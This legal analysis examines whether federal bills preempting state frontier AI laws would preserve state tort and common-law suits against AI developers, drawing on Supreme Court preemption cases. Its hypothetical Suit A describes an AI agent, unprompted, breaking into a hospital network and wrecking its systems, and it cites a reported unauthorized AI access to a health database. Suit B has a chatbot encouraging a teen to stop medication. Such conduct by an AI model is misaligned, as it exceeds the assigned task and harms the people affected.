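# Savings clauses for state tort and common-law claims in federal bills that preempt state frontier AI laws

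## What is being traded, and which lawsuits are at stake

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can both regulate companies that build artificial intelligence, and the states have acted first on the safety of the most powerful systems. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier AI, the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models. Federal lawmakers have since written several bills that would preempt those laws, meaning that federal law would displace them under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. Several of these bills are preemption bargains, in which developers would take on federal duties, such as publishing safety plans or undergoing audits, in return for relief from state law.

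State law includes more than statutes, however. Someone hurt by a careless driver or a badly designed ladder can bring a common-law claim, a lawsuit based on duties that courts have developed case by case. People are now bringing such claims against AI developers. A preemption bill may preserve these suits, end them, or be so unclear that judges have to decide. Much depends on whether the bill has a savings clause, a provision that specifies which state laws or claims the federal statute does not preempt, and on how that clause is worded. Bills often label it a "rule of construction".

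### The bargain

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, is a good example. It was sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who later developed part of it into the FRONTIER Act. The draft would stop states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum's duty-by-duty comparison of the draft with the state laws, *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), shows fairly clearly what each side would get.

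Developers would get one set of rules. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The draft would set a single deadline of 15 days, shortened to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Announcing the FRONTIER Act in July, Representative Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, contrasted uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The draft would also protect developers from stricter laws that other states have not passed yet, which is the part opponents object to most. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turns the present floor on state legislation into a ceiling (*Bipartisan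 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to publish a report with each new model and disclose serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Each developer would have to hire a licensed verifier, a private body with a federal license to assess developers' risk controls. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation.

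Most of this closely tracks what the states already require, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. A developer that complies with all three state laws would therefore give up less than the list suggests. The largest addition is an assessment by a licensed verifier every six months, though Illinois has its own audit requirement on the way. This makes it more important whether the relief covers only state AI statutes or also extends to lawsuits. The heaviest fine for a single violation under any of the three state laws is $3 million, while a jury can award many times that to one plaintiff.

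### The three state laws

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and all three put their heaviest duties on the largest developers.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue reports on new models and disclose critical incidents. Only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

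New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but has a shorter reporting deadline and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also keep their ownership filings with the state up to date.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, takes effect on the same day as New York's law and carries the same penalties. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

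None of these laws gives the general public a private right of action, which would let an injured person sue over a breach of the statute itself. New York and Illinois expressly bar such suits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's statute has no comparable bar, but only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties. It also lets employees sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and they can recover attorney's fees.

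Victims in New York and Illinois can still bring common-law claims. A hospital attacked by an AI agent cannot sue under the RAISE Act, but it can sue for negligence, because that claim does not depend on the statute. If Congress preempted all three laws, the main loss for most victims would be evidence. A plaintiff's lawyer can show a jury a developer's published safety framework and ask why the company did not follow it, and incident reports can help show what the company knew and when. Some of that evidence would still be available under a federal bill with its own publication duties.

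### How a bill can abolish a statute and spare a lawsuit

Congress can preempt state law expressly or by implication. In express preemption, the federal statute specifies which state laws it displaces, and courts decide what the words cover. A court infers conflict preemption when a company could not obey federal and state law at once, or when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. A bill that never mentions lawsuits can therefore defeat one if a developer persuades a judge that the plaintiff's claim obstructs that purpose.

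The draft Great American AI Act would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which plainly includes SB 53. It would leave in place generally applicable laws, meaning laws that apply to everyone and do not single out AI or AI developers. Negligence law appears to qualify, since it applies to surgeons and truck drivers as much as to AI companies.

Suppose a jury orders a developer to pay $40 million because it trained a model without a safety step that its competitors use. The verdict makes that way of developing a model more expensive, so the developer's lawyers can argue that the state has regulated AI development through its courts. The plaintiff's lawyers will answer that the jury applied the same duty of care it would apply to a ladder manufacturer. A judge could accept either argument, so a drafter who wants one of them to prevail has to say so in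 the bill.

The draft would also leave states free to govern the distribution and use of AI products, but use is hard to separate from development. A rule about how a company offers its chatbot to the public may be impossible to follow without retraining the model, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects courts to struggle with such laws. Common-law claims raise the same problem, because a plaintiff hurt by a product in use will often blame a decision engineers made while developing it.

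### What a plaintiff has to prove

Three claims matter most here, and they differ in who sues, what the plaintiff must show and what a court can order.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that it was foreseeable enough to make holding the defendant responsible fair. In AI cases, duty and causation are usually hard to prove, because the actions of someone else (a customer, a criminal, the victim) tend to come between the developer's conduct and the injury.

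As for what counts as reasonable care, the American judge Learned Hand reduced it to an inequality in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the accident that it would prevent, and L the loss if the accident happens. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but it captures what the two sides argue about.

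Product liability covers harm from a product that is defectively designed or made, or sold without adequate warning. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff need not prove that the maker was careless, but must show that the defendant sold the product in the course of business, that it was defective when it left the defendant's control, and that the defect injured someone using it in a foreseeable way. For a design defect, courts ask either whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits given that a safer design was feasible. For a failure to warn, the plaintiff must show that the maker knew or should have known of a risk, and that an adequate warning would have prevented or reduced the harm.

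Product liability claims require a product. The doctrine developed around physical goods and traditionally excludes services, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, so a chatbot that runs on a company's servers and answers in words fits it awkwardly. Plaintiffs can partly avoid the problem by pleading negligence, which does not require a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of platform features that harmed young users. *The platform is the product* argues that such features should also count as products, which would go further than that verdict.

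Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as the right to safe water or passable roads. The plaintiff, usually a government, must identify the public right, show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and tie it to the defendant's conduct. Courts in some states also require proof that the defendant controlled the source of the harm. A private person can sue only after suffering an injury different in kind from everyone else's. If the government wins, it can get an abatement order, which requires the defendant to stop the nuisance or pay to remedy it.

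### The suits so far

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced an early ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been a heavy user of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. Garcia sought to hold the company strictly liable for a defective design. The company replied that software is not a tangible good, so it cannot be the subject of such a claim. The court rejected that argument on May 21, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

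The judge treated the chatbot app as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360 reported in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A missing age check would seem to be a defect in the app, and a dark thought voiced by a character would seem to be an expression within it. A model's trained habit of agreeing with whatever a distressed user tells it is harder to classify, because it looks like design in that engineers can change it, but the user encounters it only as words.

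The ruling also carries less weight than readers might expect from its fame. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) was deciding whether the case could go forward, so it took Garcia's allegations as true, and it granted part of the defendants' request. The parties then settled, and the court dismissed the case in January 2026, giving them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Character.AI, its founders and Google settled four more cases in New York, Colorado and Texas at about the same time, but ABC 17 News could not learn the terms. No jury weighed the evidence in *Garcia*, and other courts are free to disagree with the ruling.

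In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suspected that interim wins of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope, but could also imagine that lawsuits would destroy the AI industry. Congressional Republicans were then proposing a moratorium on state AI laws, and Goldman thought it might or might not reduce that danger, depending on the final wording.

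*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their claims match the categories above almost exactly. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they plead strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn, and negligence on the same two grounds. Pleading both is sensible because the negligence claims can survive if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a filing described by Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it.

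In February 2026 the Superior Court of California grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits over ChatGPT in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, who are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more people filed in San Francisco on October 14, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the rest, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day. The families were still litigating on December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), and there is no reported ruling in the coordinated cases on whether ChatGPT is a product.

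In another suit, a woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has also had to answer a free-speech defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Neither defense involves preemption. A savings clause only keeps federal law from preempting a claim, and the plaintiff may still lose on other grounds.

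Some plaintiffs want a court order more than money. In April 2026 a woman who feared her former partner persuaded a San Francisco judge to make OpenAI keep the man's account locked for several weeks (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies to halt further development of frontier models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a statute that applies to businesses of every kind. A savings clause that mentions only "common law" might not protect their claim, but one that protects generally applicable law might.

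### Three test suits

Three hypothetical cases will test the bills better than the real ones, which are too unsettled and too much alike. Several drafts treat development and use differently, so in each case the plaintiff blames the developer for something it did before releasing the model and for something it did or failed to do afterwards.

In **Suit A**, a hospital sues an AI developer for negligence and seeks $40 million. A wholesaler had asked the developer's AI agent to compare the prices that hospitals pay for supplies. Without being told to break into anything, the agent found a weak password, entered the hospital's network and wrecked its scheduling and records systems. The hospital spent $18 million rebuilding them, lost $15 million in canceled procedures and paid $7 million to move patients elsewhere. It alleges that the developer never tested the agent for unprompted intrusions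 before release and did not monitor it afterwards.

Monitoring would have cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 10 percent to 2 percent. Under Hand's inequality, the precaution was worth $3.2 million a year (0.08 × $40 million), more than it cost, so leaving it out was careless. The hospital has no contract with the developer, so no terms of service limit its rights. But many state courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and the $15 million is the part most at risk. The scenario is plausible. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November by nonprofits led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, cites reports that an AI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database.

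**Suit B** is a product liability claim for $15 million. A 17-year-old with epilepsy talks to a chatbot every day for four months. In the long conversations, the chatbot comes to support his wish to stop taking his medication, and he dies of a seizure. His parents plead defective design, because the developer could have built the chatbot to repeat its safety checks every 20 messages but did not. They also plead failure to warn, because the developer told no one that its own tests had shown the safeguards failing in 2 percent of short conversations and 25 percent of long ones.

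**Suit C** is a public nuisance claim that seeks no damages. Over six months, criminals use one model in 14 attacks on a state's water utilities and emergency call centers. The attorney general alleges that the developer trained the model to be skilled at hacking without adequate safeguards, and kept selling access after the first attacks became known. The state asks for an abatement order that, until an outside tester finds the safeguards adequate, would require the developer to withhold the model's hacking abilities from any customer whose identity it has not checked. This order would require the developer to change how it runs its product, whereas a developer that loses Suit A or Suit B can pay and continue as before.

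## First step: do the preempting words reach duties made by courts?

Every preemption bill has an operative clause that names what states may no longer adopt or enforce. Drafters choose from a few nouns: law, rule, regulation, standard, requirement, order, and provision. When a jury finds a developer negligent, it enforces a duty that no legislature wrote. The Supreme Court has held that some of these nouns include such duties and others don't, though most people would treat the words as near synonyms.

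If the noun covers only statutes and agency rules, express preemption does not reach the hospital's claim in Suit A, and the developer has to rely on conflict preemption. If the noun also covers common-law duties, the hospital needs a savings clause, or narrowing words elsewhere in the sentence, to keep that claim from being expressly preempted.

### One clause, before and after an amendment

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992) is the best place to start because the Court applied two versions of one preemption clause to the same claims. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family sued three cigarette makers under New Jersey law for failing to warn her, breaking promises in their advertising and hiding what they knew, among other things. The companies argued that Congress had already settled what warnings they owed smokers,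 first in 1965, when it required a label on every pack, and again in 1969, when it strengthened the label's warning.

The 1965 act barred anyone from requiring a "statement relating to smoking and health" beyond the federal label. Seven justices held that this did not preempt damages suits. A legislature or an agency can order a company to print a particular sentence, but the common law normally makes the company pay damages for an inadequate warning and lets it choose the wording. The Court also cited a 1986 act on smokeless tobacco, in which Congress preempted state-mandated warnings but preserved damages suits, to show that preempting one does not require preempting the other.

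In 1969 Congress rewrote the part of the clause on advertising to bar any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" that was "imposed under State law". Six justices thought the new words reached damages claims, though they disagreed about how many. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the six, gave three reasons that lawyers have reused since. First, a tort suit rests on a legal duty, and a duty either requires something or prohibits it. Second, the Court had understood "state law" to include common law since at least 1938. Third, the Senate had passed a version limited to any state "statute or regulation", and the conference committee replaced those words with "State law".

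Stevens also relied on *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon*, a 1959 case in which a California court had made unions pay damages for picketing. The Court observed that an obligation to pay compensation is "a potent method of governing conduct and controlling policy". That explains why Congress might want to preempt tort claims, but whether it has done so depends on the wording of the clause. AI developers will quote the line to argue that a large verdict regulates AI development, although damages govern conduct whatever words Congress chooses. They governed cigarette makers just as much under the 1965 clause, which did not preempt suits against them.

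Deciding that the 1969 wording could reach common-law claims did not end all of them. Stevens took them one at a time and asked whether the duty behind each fitted every phrase in the clause:

- The claim that advertising after 1969 should have carried clearer warnings failed. So did the claim that cheerful advertising had neutralized the federal label.
- Claims about how the companies had tested and researched cigarettes survived, because they did not concern "advertising or promotion".
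- The claim for broken promises survived, because the companies had taken on that duty themselves and the state had not imposed it.
- Claims of deliberate fraud survived, because they rested on a general duty not to deceive people, which is not a duty "based on smoking and health".

The companies conceded that the clause did not generally bar claims over a failure to use a safer design. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by two others, would have preserved all the claims, and found the plurality's reading of the 1969 words "little short of baffling". The Court used the phrase-by-phrase method again in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008) to let smokers sue over "light" cigarettes under Maine's general ban on deceptive trade practices. It held that "based on smoking and health" describes the state's rule, so a general rule about deception does not become a rule about smoking when someone applies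 it to a cigarette.

That reasoning would help plaintiffs under any AI bill that preempts only state laws about AI, since negligence does not become a rule about AI just because the defendant in Suit A makes AI agents.

### When "law" means a statute

In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a unanimous Supreme Court held that the preempting words of the Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 did not reach a suit against a motor manufacturer. The Act barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that set a boating safety standard, or imposed an equipment requirement, different from the federal one. Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat in 1995, and the propeller of an outboard motor killed her. Her husband sued the manufacturer, Mercury Marine, arguing that a motor without a propeller guard was unreasonably dangerous.

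The Court's reasons were textual. The article "a" suggests something discrete, such as a numbered, dated statute, and the common law is not made up of discrete items. The Court also applied the maxim that a word is known by the company it keeps, so "law" next to "regulation" suggests the things that legislatures and agencies enact. If "law" were broad enough to include court decisions, it would also include regulations, and Congress would have had no reason to mention them.

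The act's savings clause, which preserved "liability at common law", supported the same reading because it implied that there were common-law cases left to save. (The Court returned to the separate question of how much effect a savings clause can have in 2026, in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*.) The Court added that Congress could rationally have spared tort claims while preempting state rules, because tort claims compensate accident victims and most regulations do not.

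The boat act's clause also contained the words "standard" and "requirement", but they did not help Mercury Marine because Congress had barred only a *law or regulation* that imposed a requirement. In an AI bill, the noun that matters is therefore the one that names what states may not adopt, even if broader nouns appear later in the sentence.

In *Preemption of Common Law Claims and the Prospects for FIFRA*, Jennifer Hendricks read *Sprietsma* as halting a growing, unacknowledged presumption in favor of preemption. State governments still rely on the decision. In a 2026 federal appeal, Ohio cited it to argue that a preemption clause referring to "law" and "regulation" in the statute on federal employees' health insurance did not cover its common-law claims.

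Adding a few nouns to the preempting words can easily remove this protection, though. In 1988 a train killed Thomas Easterwood at a road crossing in Georgia. His widow sued the railroad for running the train too fast and for failing to maintain adequate warning devices. Under the Federal Railroad Safety Act, a state could keep any "law, rule, regulation, order, or standard relating to railroad safety" until the Secretary of Transportation adopted one "covering the subject matter". In *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Easterwood* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the duties of negligence law fell within these "broad phrases". The Court spent barely two sentences on the point, citing *Cipollone*, and did not say which of the five nouns mattered.

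The Court spent far longer on "covering", which ruled out most of the preemption that the noun would have allowed. It held that a federal rule covers a subject only if it substantially subsumes that subject, and that touching on it or relating to it is not enough. The widow's speed claim failed because federal regulations set maximum speeds for each class of track. Her claim about warning devices survived because the federal rules on crossings mostly governed how states spent federal money, and the few that required particular devices did not apply, since officials had shelved the project planned for that crossing.

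In *Northwest, Inc. v. Ginsberg* (2014), the plaintiff lost because the preemption clause contained a catch-all phrase that covered common-law rules. Northwest Airlines had removed Rabbi Binyomin Ginsberg from its frequent-flyer program because it thought he complained too often. Ginsberg sued under the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty of honest dealing that courts read into contracts. The Airline Deregulation Act bars states from enforcing laws and regulations related to airline prices, routes or services, along with any "other provision having the force and effect of law" on those subjects. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a unanimous Court, held that common-law rules are provisions with the force of law, and that a judge-made rule could undermine deregulation as easily as a statute could. He distinguished *Sprietsma* on the ground that the boat act had no such catch-all.

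Ginsberg might have done better by suing over a promise the airline had made. The Court had already held in 1995, in *American Airlines v. Wolens*, that the same statute does not stop a customer from enforcing an airline's own commitments. The broken-promise claim in *Cipollone* also survived because the company had taken on the duty itself. Minnesota's duty of good faith was different because the state imposed it whether the parties wanted it or not. The exception for voluntary promises could matter for frontier developers, who publish many safety commitments. But the hospital in Suit A has no contract, so it would first have to persuade a judge that a public safety plan was a promise made to it.

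### "Requirement"

Of the nouns common in preemption clauses, "requirement" has caused the most litigation and is now the most likely to defeat plaintiffs' claims, though that was in doubt for a while. Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, requiring emergency surgery. A 1976 statute barred states from having any "requirement" for a medical device that was "different from, or in addition to" a federal one. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), her negligence and product liability claims survived, but the justices disagreed about why.

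Four justices in *Lohr* found it implausible that "requirement" covered every common-law claim, because that reading would have given immunity to an industry that Congress wanted to regulate more strictly. Four others, in an opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought that tort duties were requirements. Justice Stephen Breyer cast the deciding vote for Lohr, but agreed with O'Connor about the word. In his example, a federal rule requires a two-inch wire in a hearing aid. A state agency could not demand a one-inch wire, and it would make little sense to let a jury demand one by finding the manufacturer negligent for using the two-inch wire. So five justices accepted that a tort duty can be a requirement, even though the manufacturer lost the case. The federal appeals court in *Horn v. Thoratec Corporation* called *Lohr* "a fractured opinion".

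Lohr's design claim survived because federal law set no design requirement for it to differ from. The Food and Drug Administration had cleared the pacemaker as substantially equivalent to older models but had never decided that its design was safe. That kind of review took about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200 hours for full premarket approval.

The Court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), where a balloon catheter with full approval had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. It held 8–1, with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissenting, that federal law preempted Riegel's claims. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion for the Court set a default rule that a reference to a state's "requirements" includes its common-law duties unless Congress indicates otherwise. Scalia also suggested that tort verdicts deserve less respect than state regulations,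 because a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved.

After *Riegel*, an AI bill that preempts state "requirements" and has no savings clause should be read as preempting common-law duties within its subject. Plaintiffs can still sue over duties outside that subject, and *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) shows how many claims can survive that way. Texas peanut farmers alleged that a new weedkiller had stunted their crops. The federal pesticide statute (FIFRA) bars states from imposing "requirements for labeling or packaging in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Court accepted that common-law duties could be requirements, but it allowed the farmers' claims for defective design, negligent testing and breach of warranty because none of those duties concerned labels.

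Dow had argued that losing such a suit would push it to change its label anyway. The Court replied that a requirement is "a rule of law that must be obeyed", and that a verdict which merely gives a company a reason to do something optional is not a requirement. This is plaintiffs' best answer to *Garmon*. Damages do influence a company's conduct, but under *Bates* a court asks what the duty behind the claim requires and ignores other changes the company might make to avoid paying again.

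The farmers' claims about the label itself were harder, and the Court sent them back to the lower courts with a test to apply.

### Parallel claims, and what *Durnell* changed

A parallel claim is a state claim that survives because the state duty matches the federal one. The test in *Bates* was whether the state duty was equivalent to FIFRA's ban on "misbranded" pesticides, which include any pesticide whose label lacks a warning adequate to protect health. The duties match if every breach of the state duty is also a breach of the federal one, because the state has then added only a remedy. If a company could break the state duty while obeying the federal one, federal law preempts the state duty to the extent of the difference. The wording of the two duties can differ, and a company worried that the jury will go beyond the federal standard can ask the judge to instruct the jury on that standard.

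A state claim that enforces a duty identical to a federal one survives only if Congress leaves room for it. A clause that preempts only state requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones does so. The 1969 cigarette clause had no such phrase, so even a state duty identical to the federal one would have been a preempted "requirement". The claim must also have its own basis in state law. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients alleged that a consultant had lied to the FDA to get bone screws onto the market, and the Court held that federal law preempted the claim because policing fraud on a federal agency is the agency's job. A plaintiff whose only complaint is that a developer lied in a report to the Commerce Department would face the same problem.

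In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (June 25, 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court made parallel claims much harder to win. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label did not warn of cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved that label many times and repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer.

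Relying on *Bates*, Durnell argued that Missouri law and FIFRA both require adequate warnings, so the duties match. Most courts that had considered this argument in Roundup cases had accepted it, but the Supreme Court rejected it by seven votes to two. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it operated "at far too high a level of generality". The majority thought the state requirement should be compared with the label that the agency had approved, which Monsanto had to use until the agency approved or required a change. Missouri would have required a cancer warning and that label had none, so the state requirement was "in addition to" and "different from" the federal one.

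Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined only by Justice Neil Gorsuch. Jackson argued mainly from the text of FIFRA, which provides that registering a pesticide is no defense to a charge of misbranding and is only "prima facie" evidence of compliance. An approved label can therefore still be unlawful, so approval cannot settle what federal law requires. For example, Jackson noted that the agency approved a Roundup label in 1999 with no warning that the container could leak, and by September 2000 had fined Monsanto for misbranding because of that omission. The majority relied on the government's assurance that the agency does not bring such cases, and did not discuss the fine. The dissent seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

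*Durnell* did not decide whether common-law duties are requirements, because the parties agreed that they are and the Court treated its precedents as clear. Under the decision, an agency's ruling on a single product can now be the federal "requirement" that a tort claim has to match, even when the agency has issued no general rule on the question. A claim that conflicts with that ruling is preempted even if it matches a broad duty of adequacy in the statute.

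Only the failure-to-warn claim was before the Court, because the jury had rejected Durnell's claims for defective design and negligence, as Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* notes. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reads the holding as covering only claims for a health warning that the agency had determined was unnecessary. That seems right for pesticides, but Kavanaugh listed similar clauses in several other federal statutes and plainly expected the reasoning to apply beyond pesticides.

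In Suit B, the developer did not disclose that its safeguard failed in 2 percent of short conversations and 25 percent of long ones. A federal act might, for example, require developers to warn users of any safeguard that fails in more than 10 percent of tests, and preempt state requirements "in addition to or different from" its own. The parents could then sue over the 25 percent rate, because the developer also broke the federal rule, but not over the 2 percent rate, because a duty to disclose it would go further than the federal one.

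Now suppose the act requires only "adequate" warnings, and a federal agency approves the chatbot's warning screen. The screen mentions neither figure, and the developer may not change it without permission. Before June 2026, the parents could have argued that state and federal law both required adequate warnings. After *Durnell*, they would very probably lose, because a court would compare their claim with the approved screen.

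Most of the federal duties in the draft Great American AI Act look quite different from pesticide registration, because a developer that publishes a safety plan does not receive an official decision that the plan is good enough. In that respect, the scheme is closer to the regulation of the pacemaker in *Lohr* than to that of the catheter in *Riegel*. It would be closer to *Riegel* if developers needed a license, or a federal approval that they had to follow exactly.

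Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority in *Durnell* but wrote separately to question whether agency decisions can preempt state law, since the Supremacy Clause refers to "Laws" and agencies do not pass laws. No other justice joined that opinion. If a majority adopted this view, it would matter a good deal for AI bills that leave the details to an agency, and perhaps even more for bills that rely on private verifiers.

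### Does a tie go to the states?

Some clauses will remain ambiguous, and judges used to resolve them with the presumption against preemption. Under this rule, a court assumes that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, which include tort law, unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose", a phrase from *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947). The Court applied the presumption in *Cipollone*, which is why Stevens gave the 1969 clause a "fair but narrow" reading, and again in *CSX* and *Lohr*. The presumption was a second ground for the decision in *Bates*, where the Court said that if a clause had two plausible readings, it would ordinarily choose the one that did not preempt state law.

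Scalia never accepted that the presumption applied to express clauses, and in a separate opinion in *Cipollone* he called the rule of narrow construction "extraordinary and unprecedented". The presumption guards against courts inferring preemption that Congress never intended. The objection is that Congress shows it intended some preemption when it writes a preemption clause, so courts should read the clause in the ordinary way to find out how much. The reply is that a clause can show that Congress meant to preempt something without showing that it meant to preempt lawsuits, and people who lose their only route to compensation can fairly expect Congress to say so clearly first.

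Scalia's view has largely won. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court wrote that when a statute contains an express preemption clause, it applies no presumption against preemption and looks instead to the clause's plain wording. Because that case concerned municipal debt, lower courts have had some room to disagree. The Third Circuit still applied the presumption to tort claims over medical devices in *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), reasoning that *Franklin* had not involved a field that states traditionally regulate. The Fifth Circuit has read *Franklin* as ending the presumption for express clauses generally. State lawyers have not given up on the presumption either, and *The Law of Preemption* (2020), a manual from the National Association of Attorneys General, devotes a chapter to it.

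The majority opinion in *Durnell* does not revive or even mention the presumption, although the case involved an injured man's tort claim and a clause that the Court had once read with the presumption in mind. The dissent mentions it only to explain *Bates* and rests its own reading on the text. A sponsor who wants to protect tort claims would be unwise to rely on a judge to resolve an ambiguous clause in the plaintiff's favor.

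### From phrase to likely reach

Two of the nouns in the table below, "standard" and "order", have no clear ruling of their own. In *CSX*, the Court held that a list containing both words reached negligence, but the list also contained "law" and "rule". In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court expressly declined to decide how much it mattered that Congress used "standard" instead of "requirement". A developer would point out that lawyers call reasonable care a "standard of care", and a plaintiff would answer that in safety statutes the word usually means an agency's technical specification.

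"Order", listed next to "law" and "regulation", most likely means an order from an agency or a governor. But judges issue orders too, so the word puts the abatement order in Suit C at greater risk of preemption than a claim for damages.

The table assumes that the bill has no savings clause and that the claim falls within its subject.

| Words naming what states may not adopt or enforce | Do they reach common-law duties? | Main authority | What could change the answer |
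|---|---|---|---|
| "a law or regulation" | Probably not | *Sprietsma* | "Any law" in place of "a law" weakens the argument from grammar; extra nouns or a catch-all may defeat it |
| "requirement" | Yes, by default | *Cipollone*, *Riegel*, *Durnell* | A limit to duties "in addition to or different from" federal ones saves parallel claims |
| "standard" | Yes in a long list; unsettled alone | *CSX* | A definition, or neighboring words that suggest technical specifications |
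| "order" | Yes in a long list; alone, probably agency orders only | *CSX* | Any mention of courts or judgments, which would put abatement orders at risk |
| "provision having the force and effect of law" | Yes | *Ginsberg* | Claims based on a company's own promises can survive |

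## Second step: what does the savings clause save?

When the preemption language covers common-law duties, or might cover them, the plaintiff's case usually depends on the savings clause. Congress has no standard wording for these clauses. Some name common-law liability or particular kinds of lawsuit. Others preserve a state's "authority" or its "generally applicable" law, and judges then have to decide whether a jury verdict counts as an exercise of that authority or as generally applicable law.

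The opening words also affect how much a savings clause preserves. "Nothing in this Act" limits the whole statute, but "nothing in this section" limits only one section, so a developer can still argue that a duty elsewhere in the statute displaces the claim. An opening exception can weaken the clause even more. Counsel Stack's *Remedies as cumulative* reproduces a trucking provision that preserves remedies under "another law or common law" but begins "Except as otherwise provided in this part". The same part of the statute contains a broad preemption clause, and a defendant can argue that the preemption clause provides otherwise.

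### Clauses that name common-law liability

Under the vehicle safety statute (49 U.S.C. § 30103(e)), complying with a federal safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". A carmaker whose windows meet the federal standard may still have to defend them to a jury. Duke University's *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act* (2021), a guide to the statute's preemption provisions, classes this provision as a "compliance savings clause".

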